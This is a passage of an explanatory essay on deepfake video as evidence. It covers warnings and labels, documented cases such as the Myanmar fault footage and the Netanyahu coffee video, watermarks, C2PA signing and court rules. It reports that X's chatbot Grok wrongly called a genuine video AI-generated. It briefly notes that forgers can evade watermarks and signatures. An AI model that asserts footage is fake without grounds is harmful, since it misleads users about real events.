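The general warning had no detectable effect on whether people thought the clip was a deepfake, but it made them less sure of Carter's guilt. It lowered the guilt rating by 1.41 points for the deepfake and 0.69 for the real clip. The larger drop for the deepfake may mean that the warning improved people's judgment, but with about 40 people in each group, the test for a difference between the two drops was inconclusive.

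How much harm that warning does depends on the share of clips that are real. It cut the share of people who called Carter guilty because of the video from 86.5 to 62.5 percent for the deepfake, and from 89.7 to 82.1 percent for the real clip. If 900 of 1,000 such clips were real, viewers would lose about 69 correct judgments of guilt and avoid 24 wrong ones. If only 100 were real, they would lose 8 and avoid 216. These figures are rough because the drop for the real clip comes from a difference of three people.

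Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings. Their results only partly support this advice, because the general warning protected people against the deepfake almost as well as the specific one. The advice is better for settings where most footage is genuine.

The specific warning was false when it appeared before the real clip, but it still lowered the guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29. A repeat in September 2024 used a vegan influencer who confessed to eating a burger, and a deepfake made with generative AI. Falsely flagging the real video lowered belief in the confession from 2.00 to 1.56, but chance could explain the drop, and viewers mostly ignored the flag.

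Some participants made the opposite mistake. Of the 30 who read that the influencer's video was a deepfake and agreed that it was, half still concluded from it that she had eaten the burger. A video that viewers know is fake shouldn't change how likely they think the event is. The researchers allow that the fictional setting may have confused people, who could have thought the confession was part of the story. But *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports the same pattern in two experiments with a deepfake accusation, where a specific warning made the video seem less reliable but only partly reduced its effect on judgments of guilt. Also giving viewers reasons to distrust the witness didn't make the warning more effective.

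Specific information seems to reduce belief in deepfakes more than general advice does. In the American and Dutch study that PsyPost covered, fact-checks of particular deepfakes lowered belief in them, while media-literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect. Training may work better than warnings. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot deepfakes of politicians. This improvement is most useful when people still accept real clips as often as before.

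### Labels on individual posts

A label applies to one item, so in principle it can lower belief in fakes without affecting belief in anything else. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw twelve posts containing still images, six authentic and six generated or altered with AI. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event shown had really happened.

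Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels on some images also raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.019. The rise was 0.024 for authentic images and 0.011 for unlabelled fakes, but the figure for fakes is statistically uncertain and the study was too small to establish that the two differ.

Some rise in belief in unlabeled pictures is reasonable. If a platform labels half of all generated pictures and never labels a real one, a missing label doubles the odds that a picture is real, so a viewer who started at 50 percent should move to 67 percent. Participants moved much less, but they could not know how many fakes had gone unlabeled. The danger is on platforms that label very few fakes, where a missing label is almost no evidence that a picture is real but may still reassure viewers.

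Labels can also mislead viewers who take them to mean that an event didn't happen, because generated footage can depict real events. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI-generated content under European law, cites experiments in which labels reduced belief in true claims that came with AI-generated material. It also cites evidence that people engage less with labelled posts, which gives creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI. *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that labels on AI-generated posts about science made true information less credible and false claims more credible.

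### What people lose when they ignore true footage

The Romney clip is a small example of the loss of accountability. Voters who dismissed it missed a true fact about a politician's record, and he had one less position to explain. If this happens often enough, cameras do less to deter officials from lying. Viewers who feel free to doubt any video are also unlikely to doubt all of it equally. If they treat video as the participants in the meta-analysis treated headlines, they will mostly doubt footage that embarrasses their own side.

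When reporters can't enter a war zone, a resident's phone video may be the first sign that soldiers have killed civilians, and at that stage it mainly helps investigators decide where to look. Following a false lead wastes some days of work, but ignoring a true one may mean that nobody photographs the bodies, collects the cartridge cases or records the names of other witnesses before they scatter. Investigators who come to believe the video two years later can't recover that evidence. Opening an inquiry should therefore require far less certainty than convicting someone.

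*Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of Twitter posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, in which the most common kind of deepfake-related misinformation was the claim that real media were deepfakes. The analysis counted posts, so it doesn't show how many readers believed the claim or stopped trusting real footage as a result.

In early warning, wrongly doubting real footage does harm within minutes. Viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues rejected about 52 percent of real nature clips and 61 percent of nature clips that an AI tool had extended beyond the original frame. For footage of this kind, the impression that a clip looks generated is therefore hardly evidence that it is. If the emergency officer has a credence of 5 percent that the dam has burst and then decides that the video looks artificial, those rates would justify lowering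 her credence only to about 4.3 percent. That is still twice the threshold for evacuating, but an officer who treats her impression as decisive will not order an evacuation.

### Suspicion as a cheap defence

General suspicion of footage can seem sensible. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) reports that hundreds of AI-generated videos spread on X during the conflict with Iran, and that one showing missiles falling on Tel Aviv fooled a former French ambassador. If most viral clips in such a week are fabricated, a person who doubts them all will usually be right without having to check any.

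The argument is sound for many viewers. In the bottom row of the table, where nine clips in ten are fake, rejecting whatever looks generated discards 23 real clips and catches 543 fakes. Viewers who would do nothing about a clip either way have a B close to zero. Declining to share an unchecked clip also loses them little and protects other people.

But much of the harm from doubt falls on people other than the doubter. The resident who filmed the killings needs strangers to care, while a stranger who dismisses the footage loses nothing. A viewer who considers only her own losses will require too much evidence on a public question, such as whether to demand an inquiry.

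People can also manipulate the mix of clips. Suppose an army shells a hospital and residents post 100 genuine clips. At roughly two dollars per MAGI-2 clip, the army's supporters could add 900 fakes of the same shelling for about $1,800. If viewers then dismiss all 1,000 because most are fake, the supporters have succeeded in discrediting the genuine footage.

Viewers reject fewer real clips if they doubt only footage from less reliable sources. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 clips, 500 come from anonymous accounts, and 50 of those are real. The other 500 come from accounts with a good record, and 450 of those are real. A viewer as accurate as the RA-Bench reviewers who rejected only the anonymous clips that looked generated would catch 271 fakes and lose 11 real clips. Applying the same rule to the other accounts would catch another 30 fakes but lose another 103 real clips.

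## Documented cases of rare events, believed fakes and doubted recordings

Participants in the experiments on denials and warnings knew only what the researchers told them about a clip. Outside the laboratory, people can visit the place, look for other recordings or wait a day. Viewers had reason to question a real video of the ground tearing open in Myanmar, an AI-generated video of a bear cub being rescued, and a real video of Israel's prime minister buying coffee. In each case, somebody settled the matter with evidence from outside the clip.

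### A fault moving past a security camera

On 28 March 2025 the Sagaing fault in Myanmar broke along more than 450 kilometres, causing a magnitude 7.7 earthquake near Mandalay. By the next day people were sharing a picture and a clip in which the earth seemed to have cracked in two. Fact Crescendo's *AI-Generated Visualization of Earth's Crack Misleadingly Linked to Myanmar's Earthquake* (2025) reports that the scene came from Midjourney, an AI image generator, and that one copy was shared more than 20,000 times. The German broadcaster DW found that a TikTok clip of a damaged skyscraper in Thailand, with more than 780,000 views, was also AI-generated. EBU Spotlight's *Videos of UNESCO World Heritage Site Bagan in Myanmar* describes two false clips of ruins among the pagodas at Bagan, both with a video generator's logo in the corner.

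Genuine footage of the ground splitting appeared six weeks later, on 11 May, when Htin Aung, a Singaporean engineer, posted a recording from a solar farm's security camera on Facebook. A YouTube channel that collects material about the earthquake republished it. Gizmodo's *Shocking Video Shows Earth Tearing Open During Myanmar's Earthquake in March* (2025) describes a view of a gate and a long concrete drive. After about eight seconds the gate begins to rattle, then everything shakes, a distant pylon buckles, and the right-hand side of the picture slides forward past the left.

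Satellite images from before and after the earthquake show, independently of the clip, that the ground moved several metres along the fault. It was more surprising that a camera had been pointing at the right spot. Viewers had also seen six weeks of fakes on the same theme. If there was a one in 100 chance that a genuine recording would turn up and a one in ten chance that somebody would fake one, the odds would be ten to one against the clip being genuine.

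But the YouTube post gave the camera's coordinates, so anyone could check the site in satellite pictures or in person. If half the people with a genuine recording would give a location that others could check, and only one forger in 200 would, the coordinates multiply the odds that the clip is genuine by 100. Credence in the clip should then be 91 percent, before anyone has measured anything. These figures are invented, but they show how much a checkable detail can raise credence.

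### Measuring the slip

Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Video-based Direct Time Series Measurement of Along-Strike Slip*, measured objects at the solar farm that also appear in the video. They tracked a plant pot on the far side of the fault from frame to frame, using the distance between two pots as a ruler, and estimated that it moved about 2.8 metres. Someone may have shifted the pots after the earthquake, although staff thought any shift was small. Tracking the corner of a solar panel, visible through a fence with evenly spaced bars, gave 2.87 metres. The pot and the panel are at different distances from the camera, so the agreement suggests that the video shows a real three-dimensional space, although a careful computer simulation could pass the same test.

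A concrete kerb that crosses the fault is harder to dismiss, because people can still inspect it. One part now lies 1.93 metres out of line with the other. Gao and colleagues treat this as a minimum for the fault's movement, since the nearer part of the kerb also moved and stiff concrete resists being pulled along.

Latour, Lebihain and colleagues (2025), in *Direct estimation of earthquake source properties from a single CCTV camera*, set the scale of the footage by measuring the distance between two plant boxes in satellite imagery. They calculated that the ground slid about 3 metres in 1.4 seconds, reaching about 3.5 metres a second. They put the uncertainty in the distance at about 20 percent. Kearse and Kaneko (2025), in *Curved Fault Slip Captured by CCTV Video*, found that the ground moved along a curve. Geologists already knew of curved scratches on exposed faults, and the magazine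 Eos reports that Kearse had earlier linked their shape to the direction in which a fault breaks. A forger would have needed that knowledge, or luck, to include the curve.

Several teams measured the same file and got broadly similar results, which shows that they measured well but adds little evidence that the video is authentic. The independent evidence comes from the kerb, the satellites and the seismographs, and it doesn't match the video in every respect.

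Satellite images put the displacement near the site at 4 to 5 metres, compared with about 3 in the video. Hirano (2026) suggests in *Co-seismic surface fault displacement captured in videos* that the ground on either side of the main crack absorbed the rest. The video differs more from the US Geological Survey's model of the earthquake, which is based on distant seismograph recordings. In that model, the ground at the solar farm slides for about 16 seconds at no more than about 0.2 metres a second. Latour and colleagues attribute the difference to the model, which gives only about 6 seconds for a point ten kilometres further north. There was no seismograph at the farm to check the video or the model against.

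Hirano, Doke and Maeda (2025), in *Supershear-subshear-supershear rupture sequence during the 2025 Mandalay Earthquake in Myanmar*, examined a third discrepancy. A station 246 kilometres south of the epicentre recorded the rupture about 50 seconds after the earthquake began, so the fault ruptured at an average of 4.9 kilometres a second. That is faster than shear waves, the strong sideways shaking that an earthquake sends out. Yet in the video the strong shaking arrives about two seconds before the ground slides, so the waves were ahead of the rupture.

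They infer that the tear slowed to about 3 kilometres a second before it reached the camera and sped up again afterwards. They devised this account to fit both records, so the fit proves little by itself. Satellite images support it, showing that the slip drops to 2 or 3 metres on a stretch 40 to 60 kilometres south of the epicentre, just before the inferred slowdown. The gate in the video supports it too. In their simulations, a slowing tear pushes the ground east just before the slip, while a steadily fast one pushes it west. The gate moves as an eastward jolt would move it, a detail few forgers would have known to get right.

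The camera's clock reads 12:46 when the ground slips, more than four minutes before the earthquake began. The discrepancy is weak evidence of fakery, though a doubter could have cited it. Slow clocks are common on security cameras, and a forger working from news reports would probably have used the official time.

A second recording of this kind appeared on 14 August 2026, two weeks after an earthquake in Kumamoto, Japan, opened a crack across a rice paddy. A convenience store's camera filmed the crack opening, but the public clip is a handheld recording of a screen playing the original, so anyone checking it for traces of generation would be examining a re-recording. Field surveyors had photographed the crack on 31 July and measured a sideways shift of 105 centimetres and a vertical shift of 90. Hirano found movements of similar size in both directions in the video. The survey came before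 the clip, so the clip can't have influenced it, although a forger could have copied the survey's figures.

Authentic footage from Myanmar also misled people. Security-camera film of shelves falling on a worker in a Mandalay shop circulated again as a scene from the 30 July 2025 earthquake off Kamchatka, Russia. The Quint (2025) names two news organisations that repeated the claim.

### A meteorite on a front path

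In July 2024, Laura Kelly and her partner came home from a walk in Prince Edward Island, Canada, and found a star-shaped patch of grey dust on their front path. Their security camera had recorded something hitting the path with a crack and a puff of dust. The University of Alberta's *Sound and video of meteorite impact recorded together for the first time* (2025) reports that Kelly's father, who lives nearby and had heard the impact, suggested it was a meteorite and sent them to the university's reporting service.

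The service's records supply a prior, which is rare in cases like this. Chris Herd, who curates the university's meteorite collection, gets about ten inquiries a week, and 99.9 percent of the rocks are not meteorites, which leaves about one meteorite every two years. The falling object appears in only a frame or two of the video, and a stone thrown from out of view would also raise dust. Even if the video multiplied the odds of a meteorite by 100, the credence would rise only from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent.

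Herd recognised a meteorite from photographs, then visited ten days after the fall, measured a dent two centimetres square in the path and took samples for analysis. The University of Alberta's *What does a space rock sound like when it hits the ground?* identifies the meteorite as an ordinary chondrite, a common type of stony meteorite. Even without the video, the fragments would have been enough to show that a meteorite had reached the path, but the video remains the main evidence of when it fell and how it sounded. The Meteoritical Society published the video with its report on the fall, according to the news agency AP.

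### An officer, a bear cub and Hume's remark on wonder

On 30 September 2026 an account on X posted a clip of an officer helping a mother bear free her cub from a concrete highway barrier. The caption named neither the officer nor the road. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) describes two tests. The detection service Hive Moderation judged a nine-second extract 92.7 percent likely to be AI-generated. An OpenAI checking tool then found a watermark in a still from the clip, which showed that the video was made with OpenAI's software.

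A viewer could have found good reason to doubt the clip without either tool. Some officer somewhere may well have freed a bear cub. But passing drivers might also have filmed a rescue on a highway, and the officer's police force would probably have told the local newspaper. Suppose that in a given month the viewer had a 2 percent chance of seeing film of a real rescue like this and a 20 percent chance of seeing a generated version. The clip would then have about a 9 percent chance of being real. A search that found no officer's name, no police statement and no second angle would lower that further.

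A viewer who learns of the watermark should stop treating the clip as evidence and return to what she thought about bears and police officers before she saw it.

Hume thought that people's pleasure in surprise leads them to pass on marvels and sometimes to invent them. The bear video fits his remark, as does a generated clip, fact-checked by the same site, of gymnasts forming a very tall human pyramid in ten seconds. The Myanmar fakes fit it better. The earthquake killed more than 3,000 people and left widespread ruins, yet the scenes people generated and shared included the earth split in two and one of the country's most famous sights in rubble.

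Such cases support Hume less than they seem to, because fact-checkers also prefer marvels and would not check a generated clip of an empty road. Testing Hume's remark properly would require sampling generated clips of every kind and comparing how often they show marvels with how often authentic footage does.

The motive behind the Myanmar picture is uncertain. Fact Crescendo calls it a visualisation, so it may have begun as an open illustration that other people then shared as news. If so, it supports Hume's point about people who enjoy telling of wonders, but it isn't evidence about people who set out to invent them. A viewer who had learned from the March fakes to dismiss every clip of the ground tearing open would have wrongly rejected the genuine one in May.

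### A prime minister buys coffee

Most of the doubt in March 2026 was about real videos. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February, and in the second week of March rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, traces the rumours to an unfounded claim on 9 March that a missile had killed his brother. Two days later Netanyahu missed a meeting of military ministers, and a clip appeared of a man who looked like him lying on rubble. Two rescue workers in the clip seemed to merge and a third vanished, which suggests it was AI-generated.

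On 12 March, Netanyahu held a press conference by video link. People circulated a screenshot in which his right hand seemed to have six fingers, and concluded that his government had generated the video to hide his death. In *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference* (2026), Tuquero explains that the full recording shows five fingers on each hand, and that light on his palm probably made it look like an extra finger. Netanyahu had also answered reporters' questions live.

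The screenshot was poor evidence even before anyone looked at the rest of the video. Half an hour of video at 25 frames a second contains 45,000 frames, and a great many people were searching them for something odd. They were very likely to find a strange frame even in a genuine recording, so finding one is almost no evidence that the recording is fake.

Netanyahu replied on 15 March with a video of himself buying coffee near Jerusalem, joking about the rumours and holding up both hands. Viewers objected that the coffee should have spilled and that the till showed the year 2024. NDTV (2026) reports that Grok, X's chatbot, told a user that the video was AI-generated. One widely noticed post, which IBTimes UK's *Where Is Netanyahu?* (2026) reproduces, put the likelihood that it was AI-generated at 78.9 percent. The video was genuine, although that figure is similar to the 92.7 percent for the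 bear cub.

Some doubt about the videos of Netanyahu was reasonable. Lubell and Elwelly (2026) note in the Reuters report *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead* that journalists had had little or no access to his wartime visits and that his office had supplied the videos. If he had died, his office would have had the strongest reason to fake a video.

The doubters' second step, inferring from a generated video that the prime minister was dead, was also sound within limits. Suppose that in 100,000 situations like this one the leader is dead in 2,000, a figure that favours the rumour. His office posts a generated video in a tenth of those cases. In the other 98,000 he is alive, and his office posts a real video 50% of the time and a generated one 0.1% of the time.

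| Situation | Real video | Generated video |
|---|---|---|
| Leader dead | 0 | 200 |
| Leader alive | 49,000 | 98 |

If a video in the right-hand column turned out to be generated, the chance that the leader was dead would be 67 percent. But only about 0.6 percent of the videos are generated, so a viewer who thinks one is generated is probably wrong. Someone as accurate as the average reviewer in RA-Bench, the test built from crisis footage, would label about 11,170 real videos and 180 generated ones as generated, and 121 of those 180 came from the office of a dead leader. A viewer who thought the coffee looked wrong should therefore have put the chance of his death at about 1 percent, down from the 2 percent she started with.

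Evidence from outside the video then removed most of the remaining doubt. On the same day, Reuters matched the interior to older pictures of the café and confirmed the date from several photos and videos of the visit that the café had posted. Tuquero matched beams and shelves to a video that the café's designers had published six months earlier. Tests of the footage were less decisive. GetReal Security, which Hany Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results but established that the till showed a date in 2026.

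None of this stopped the rumour quickly. The monitoring tool Rolli IQ counted 218,580 uses of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. That total includes jokes and denials, so it measures how much people talked about the claim, not how many believed it. Evidence that a politician is alive also keeps accumulating after such a rumour. By October, for example, the French president was complaining about what Netanyahu had said about France.

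### Macron and the images he didn't name

Demonstrations across France on 17 October 2026 turned into some of the country's worst riots in years. The protests grew out of students' complaints about schools and wider anger over living costs, but Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu linked the violence to immigration and Islamism. AFP's *Macron dénonce «des dirigeants qui font campagne»* (2026) reports that on 21 October Emmanuel Macron, speaking in Doha, accused foreign leaders of campaigning at France's expense. Macron also complained of AI-generated images of "scenes that never happened", a phrase Boero (2026) uses as the title of *Des scènes qui ne se sont jamais passées*.

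*Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) cites an Associated Press report that Macron neither identified the images nor explained how anyone had established that they were false. According to the article, Reuters documented clashes and fires, while *Le Monde* described livestreamed looting and allegedly AI-generated pictures, including pictures of a protester in a Pink Panther costume and an elderly couple whom rioters had supposedly stripped. The German broadcaster ZDF examined other synthetic and misleading images.

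The riots were real, but Macron was probably right that some of the pictures were fake. Nobody has shown that he dismissed a genuine recording, as Popular AI acknowledges, so the episode is not an example of the liar's dividend. However, it could easily have helped someone who wanted to dismiss real footage as fake.

His remark was about images in general, so a viewer who had already allowed for fakes learned nothing from it about any particular clip. If he had named a clip and explained how it was checked, she could have lowered her belief in that clip alone. The experiments on politicians who call real video fake tested denials of a specific recording. A general remark is harder to study and to refute, because no single clip can prove it wrong.

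### Four thousand tweets about deepfakes

Researchers had already studied claims that real footage is fake during an earlier war, in Ukraine. In *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) read 4,869 tweets and sorted them by theme. The tweets were in English, German and French, dated from the first seven months of 2022, and mentioned deepfakes together with Ukraine, Vladimir Putin or Volodymyr Zelensky. Much of the misinformation came from people calling real media deepfakes. Some users believed that world leaders had died and been replaced by deepfakes, a claim people made about Netanyahu four years later.

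Deepfakes played a smaller part in the war in Ukraine than the talk about them might suggest. The best known, which showed Zelensky surrendering, appeared on a hacked Ukrainian news site in mid-March 2022. It was crude, his government had warned people to expect something like it, and he quickly exposed it. In June the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna said that a deepfake of Kyiv's mayor had fooled them in video calls. Twomey and colleagues think it more likely that the caller had edited together clips of an old interview or altered the lip movements in it. In 2021 politicians had wrongly blamed a deepfake for a similar prank that needed only make-up and a well-chosen camera angle.

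The study can't show whether doubting real footage was more common than believing fakes, because it collected only tweets containing the word "deepfake". Someone who believed the Zelensky video would have written that Ukraine was surrendering, without mentioning deepfakes, so the search would have missed the tweet. People who suspected that a real video was fake were quite likely to use the word. The method was therefore bound to find more doubt about real footage than belief in fakes, whichever was more common.

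### Clips that fact-checkers never see

Archives of fact-checks have a similar bias, so the share of fakes in them may differ from the share among all surprising footage. Suppose fact-checkers investigated the 200 clips in an archive and found that 150 were fake. We could infer that three-quarters of surprising footage is fake only if fake and genuine clips were equally likely to enter the archive.

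| How many times likelier a fake is to enter the archive than a genuine clip | Share of all such footage that is fake |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 100 | 2.9% |

The same archive is compatible with every row. Fact-checkers work on clips that have spread and that somebody has questioned. They have no reason to check a genuine film that everyone believes at once, such as one of a burst water main, and this pushes the true share down the table. They also miss fakes good enough to raise no suspicion, which pushes it up. They catch careless forgers most easily. The Bagan clips still carried the generator's logo, and the bear clip carried a watermark that anyone could look for. Nobody has measured how these effects balance.

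Fact-checking archives also cover more than generated video. Besides the cracked earth, Fact Crescendo lists other false claims about the Myanmar earthquake. One concerned a generated video of the aftermath, but others involved an old video from Taiwan and meditating monks presented as victims. Using the length of such a list to measure AI fakery would therefore overstate it. Archives include real footage falsely called fake, like the Netanyahu coffee video, only when the accusation is prominent enough to need an answer, so less prominent accusations against unknown witnesses go uncounted.

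Estimating the share would require a random sample of the surprising clips people watch, including those nobody has questioned, and enough time to trace each one to whoever filmed or generated it.

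## Watermarks, signed recordings and court rules

Tracing a clip to whoever filmed or generated it can take a fact-checker days. A watermark or a provenance record can cut that to seconds, if the clip carries one and the checker uses the right tool. Courts have long relied on sworn testimony about where a recording came from.

### How a generator marks a video

A simple invisible watermark uses a secret list, kept by the owner of a video generator, that assigns +1 or −1 at random to each pixel in a frame. Before releasing the frame, the generator makes each pixel one step brighter or darker according to the list, on a scale of 256 steps, which is too small a change to see. To check a frame, a detector subtracts the frame's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the result by the pixel's number on the list and adds up the products. In an unmarked frame, the positive and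 negative products nearly cancel. If the frame has a million pixels and their brightness typically varies by 50 steps, the total usually lies within 100,000 of zero. In a marked frame, every pixel contributes an extra 1, so the total is about a million.

If heavy compression removes nine-tenths of the pattern, the total falls to about 100,000. A detector that flagged every frame with a total above that level would catch half of the damaged marks and wrongly flag one unmarked frame in 44. A higher threshold would wrongly flag fewer frames but miss more marks.

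SynthID, Google's watermarking system, uses two neural networks. One learns to make faint changes across each frame of a video, and the other learns to detect them. The networks train together, so the changes can be invisible and still survive ordinary cropping and compression.

Anyone can now check for these marks. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* explains that people can upload an image, video or audio clip to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and ask whether Google's AI made or altered it, or run the same check in Search and Chrome. OpenAI adopted SynthID and released its own checking tool, Verify, in 2026. But Gemini recognises only content from Google's tools, as Lead Stories noted when it used Verify on the clip of the rescued bear cub. Someone who asked only Gemini about that clip would have correctly learned that Google hadn't made it, but might have concluded that it was real.

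The marks are now common. Google counted 20 billion marked items when it added image checks to Gemini. By May 2026 the total had passed 100 billion images and videos, and people had used the check in Gemini 50 million times, or about once for every 2,000 marked items, according to daily.dev's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. According to Windows Report's *Google Expands AI Verification Tools Across Gemini, Search, Chrome, and Pixel*, ElevenLabs, which generates speech, and the South Korean company Kakao have also adopted the marks, and NVIDIA is marking the output of its Cosmos video models.

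A forger can avoid a watermark by using a generator that doesn't add one, or by running an open-weight model and removing the step that adds it. EBU Spotlight reports that internet users have also built tools that they claim strip SynthID marks from finished files.

It is much less clear how often marks survive posting. Lead Stories found the bear clip's mark in a single still, six days after the video appeared on X, so at least one mark survived a platform's processing. Cases like this can't show how often marks survive, because a fact-checker who finds no mark usually can't tell whether the platform destroyed it or the clip never had one.

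### What a missing mark is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of generated clips carry a mark that a viewer's tool can read, and that no authentic clip does. A viewer who finds a mark knows that the clip is synthetic, however sure she was that it was real. Finding no mark is weaker evidence, because it happens with every authentic clip and with 40 percent of generated ones. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, which would raise an even chance that the clip is authentic to 71 percent.

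| Generated clips with a readable mark | Factor by which a missing mark multiplies the odds of authenticity | Credence from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 90% | 10 | 91% |
| 99% | 100 | 99% |

A missing watermark is strong evidence that a clip wasn't generated only when nearly every generator adds one and nearly every mark survives. Even then, it rules out only one source of false footage. In the example of the mayor's punch, the viewer's credence was 47 percent when no check could catch a generated clip. If 60 percent of generated clips carry a mark and she finds none, her credence should rise to 66 percent. If every generated clip carried one, her credence would rise to 89 percent. The remaining doubt would come from old clips with new captions and from staged scenes, which are real camera recordings.

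The average also covers people who make synthetic video for different reasons. Suppose that of 100 generated clips, 80 come from people who are joking or careless, and 60 of those carry a readable mark. The other 20 come from people who intend to deceive and have made sure their clips carry no readable mark. The overall rate is still 60 percent, but half of the 40 unmarked clips are deliberate deceptions, compared with a fifth of all 100. If somebody had a strong reason to fake a piece of footage, a missing mark should therefore count as almost no evidence that it is real.

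A mark can also appear on footage of a real event, because SynthID covers files that Google's AI has only edited. A witness might use an AI tool to sharpen a dark video, or someone who wanted to discredit the video could run a copy through the same tool and circulate the marked version. If one authentic clip in a hundred carried a mark for such reasons, a viewer who was 83 percent sure that a clip was authentic should drop to about 8 percent on finding one. The mark would no longer be proof, so she should look for an earlier copy.

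### How a camera signs a file

The C2PA standard takes its name from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the group of companies and organisations behind it. It describes how to attach a provenance record, which the group calls Content Credentials. A camera that follows the standard works in four steps:

1. It calculates a hash of the recording, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the file.
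2. It writes a record containing the hash and details such as the device and the time.
3. It signs the record with a private key, a secret number stored in the device.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority vouches that the key belongs to a genuine device.

Anyone can then recalculate the hash, compare it with the one in the record and use the matching public key to confirm the signature. An editing program that follows the standard adds its own signed record, which lists the changes and links to the camera's record.

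Google's Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to sign photographs in its own camera app. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Google is extending signing to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10, and that Gemini will show whether a file is an unaltered camera original or which tools changed it. Most phones are not recent Pixels, so most genuine footage still has no signature.

Posting a video also damages signatures more than watermarks, because a watermark is part of the picture while a C2PA record is stored beside it in the file. When a platform recompresses a video, the hash in the record no longer matches, and many platforms discard the record entirely. A platform can prevent this loss by reading the camera's record on upload and signing a new one. Meta plans to support Content Credentials, but a clip may pass through several apps before reaching a viewer, and each has to preserve the chain of signed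 records.

A valid signature shows that a particular device produced the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene was genuine. The BBC's staged spaghetti harvest would have carried a valid signature. A forger can play a generated clip on a high-quality screen and film it with a signing phone, just as somebody filmed a screen to produce the public clip of the crack opening in Kumamoto. If the camera also recorded distances, they might show that it was pointing at something flat.

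Even so, a signature can greatly increase the credence a clip deserves. In the example of the mayor's punch, that credence was 47 percent. Suppose half of the genuine clips have a valid signature, and so do half of the staged ones, since people who stage scenes use the same phones as everyone else. Suppose also that one generated clip in fifty is a signed recording of a screen, and that the signed date reveals all the old clips. The credence in a signed clip of the punch is then 94 percent. Two-thirds of the remaining doubt comes from filmed screens and a third from staged scenes.

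The danger is that people may distrust recordings without signatures. Starling Lab's *This Isn’t Our First Rodeo* (2026) summarises a talk by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, who worries that some people will own $9,000 cameras that sign their files while others have ordinary phones. Lawyers could encourage jurors to distrust unsigned recordings, and the people who lost credibility would often be those jurors already doubt. Phones that sign their files make signing cheaper, but the problem remains for anyone with an older phone. Where few phones sign their files, a missing signature should hardly change a juror's mind.

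### How a court admits a recording

Delfino's *Deepfakes on Trial* discusses the two main ways American courts establish that a recording is genuine, the pictorial communication theory and the silent witness theory. Under the first, somebody who was present testifies that the recording fairly shows what happened, and the video illustrates that testimony, much as a diagram would. The second applies to recordings that no witness can vouch for, such as film from a cash machine at night. The party offering the recording must show that the equipment worked reliably and that nobody tampered with the file afterwards.

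Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows for both methods. Its examples include testimony from a witness with knowledge and evidence that a process or system produces an accurate result. The party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. A judge who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a video is authentic may still have to let the jury see it, if reasonable jurors could find it authentic.

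Synthetic video causes trouble for both methods. A witness may sincerely vouch for a fake clip that looks like what she remembers, especially if she wasn't watching at the decisive moment. Proof that a shop's camera works well doesn't rule out that somebody swapped the file on the way to court. For the first problem, Pfefferkorn suggests that judges accept a witness's word for a video only if she was at the scene, an interpretation that only a minority now follow. Recognising the defendant's face would no longer be enough. Courts have tightened their practice before. According to Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025), judges often demanded negatives or scrutinised timestamps when photographs and video first appeared as evidence.

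### Two disputes in California

The best-known attempt to cast doubt on genuine recordings in court came from Tesla's lawyers in 2023. Walter Huang's family had sued the company after he died in a 2018 crash in Mountain View while his Tesla was on Autopilot. The family's lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded remarks, including a 2016 interview in which he said that two Tesla models could already drive themselves more safely than a person. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk couldn't remember the details and was the subject of many deepfakes, so the company could neither admit nor deny that the recordings were authentic.

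Judge Evette Pennypacker rejected the argument, reasoning that it would let any famous person say anything in public and later avoid responsibility because the recording might be fake. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions for up to three hours. Tesla settled the case in 2024.

People sometimes describe this as a false claim that the recording was fake, as an audience member did at a court technology conference covered by Government Technology's *Courts Consider the Coming Risks of Deepfake Evidence*. The lawyers actually made a vaguer argument that could apply to any recording of Musk. It was also weak on the facts, because he gave the 2016 interview in front of an audience and it was online before the first face-swapping tools spread in 2017. The false-footage rate for that interview was close to zero, whatever it is for a clip of Musk that appears today.

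In Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, a 2025 housing dispute in Alameda County, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a fabricated video of a witness as Exhibit 6C. According to Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm*, which summarises reporting by NBC News, Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed a monotonous voice, a fuzzy face and twitching movements that repeated. She concluded that the video was a deepfake and threw out the case.

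The outcome is reassuring about penalties but much less so about detection, because Kolakowski caught a poor fake by looking at it. The students who reviewed clips from Seedance 2.0 for RA-Bench accepted about half of them as real, and there is no reason to think judges would do much better with a fake of that quality.

### Perfect fakes and lying witnesses

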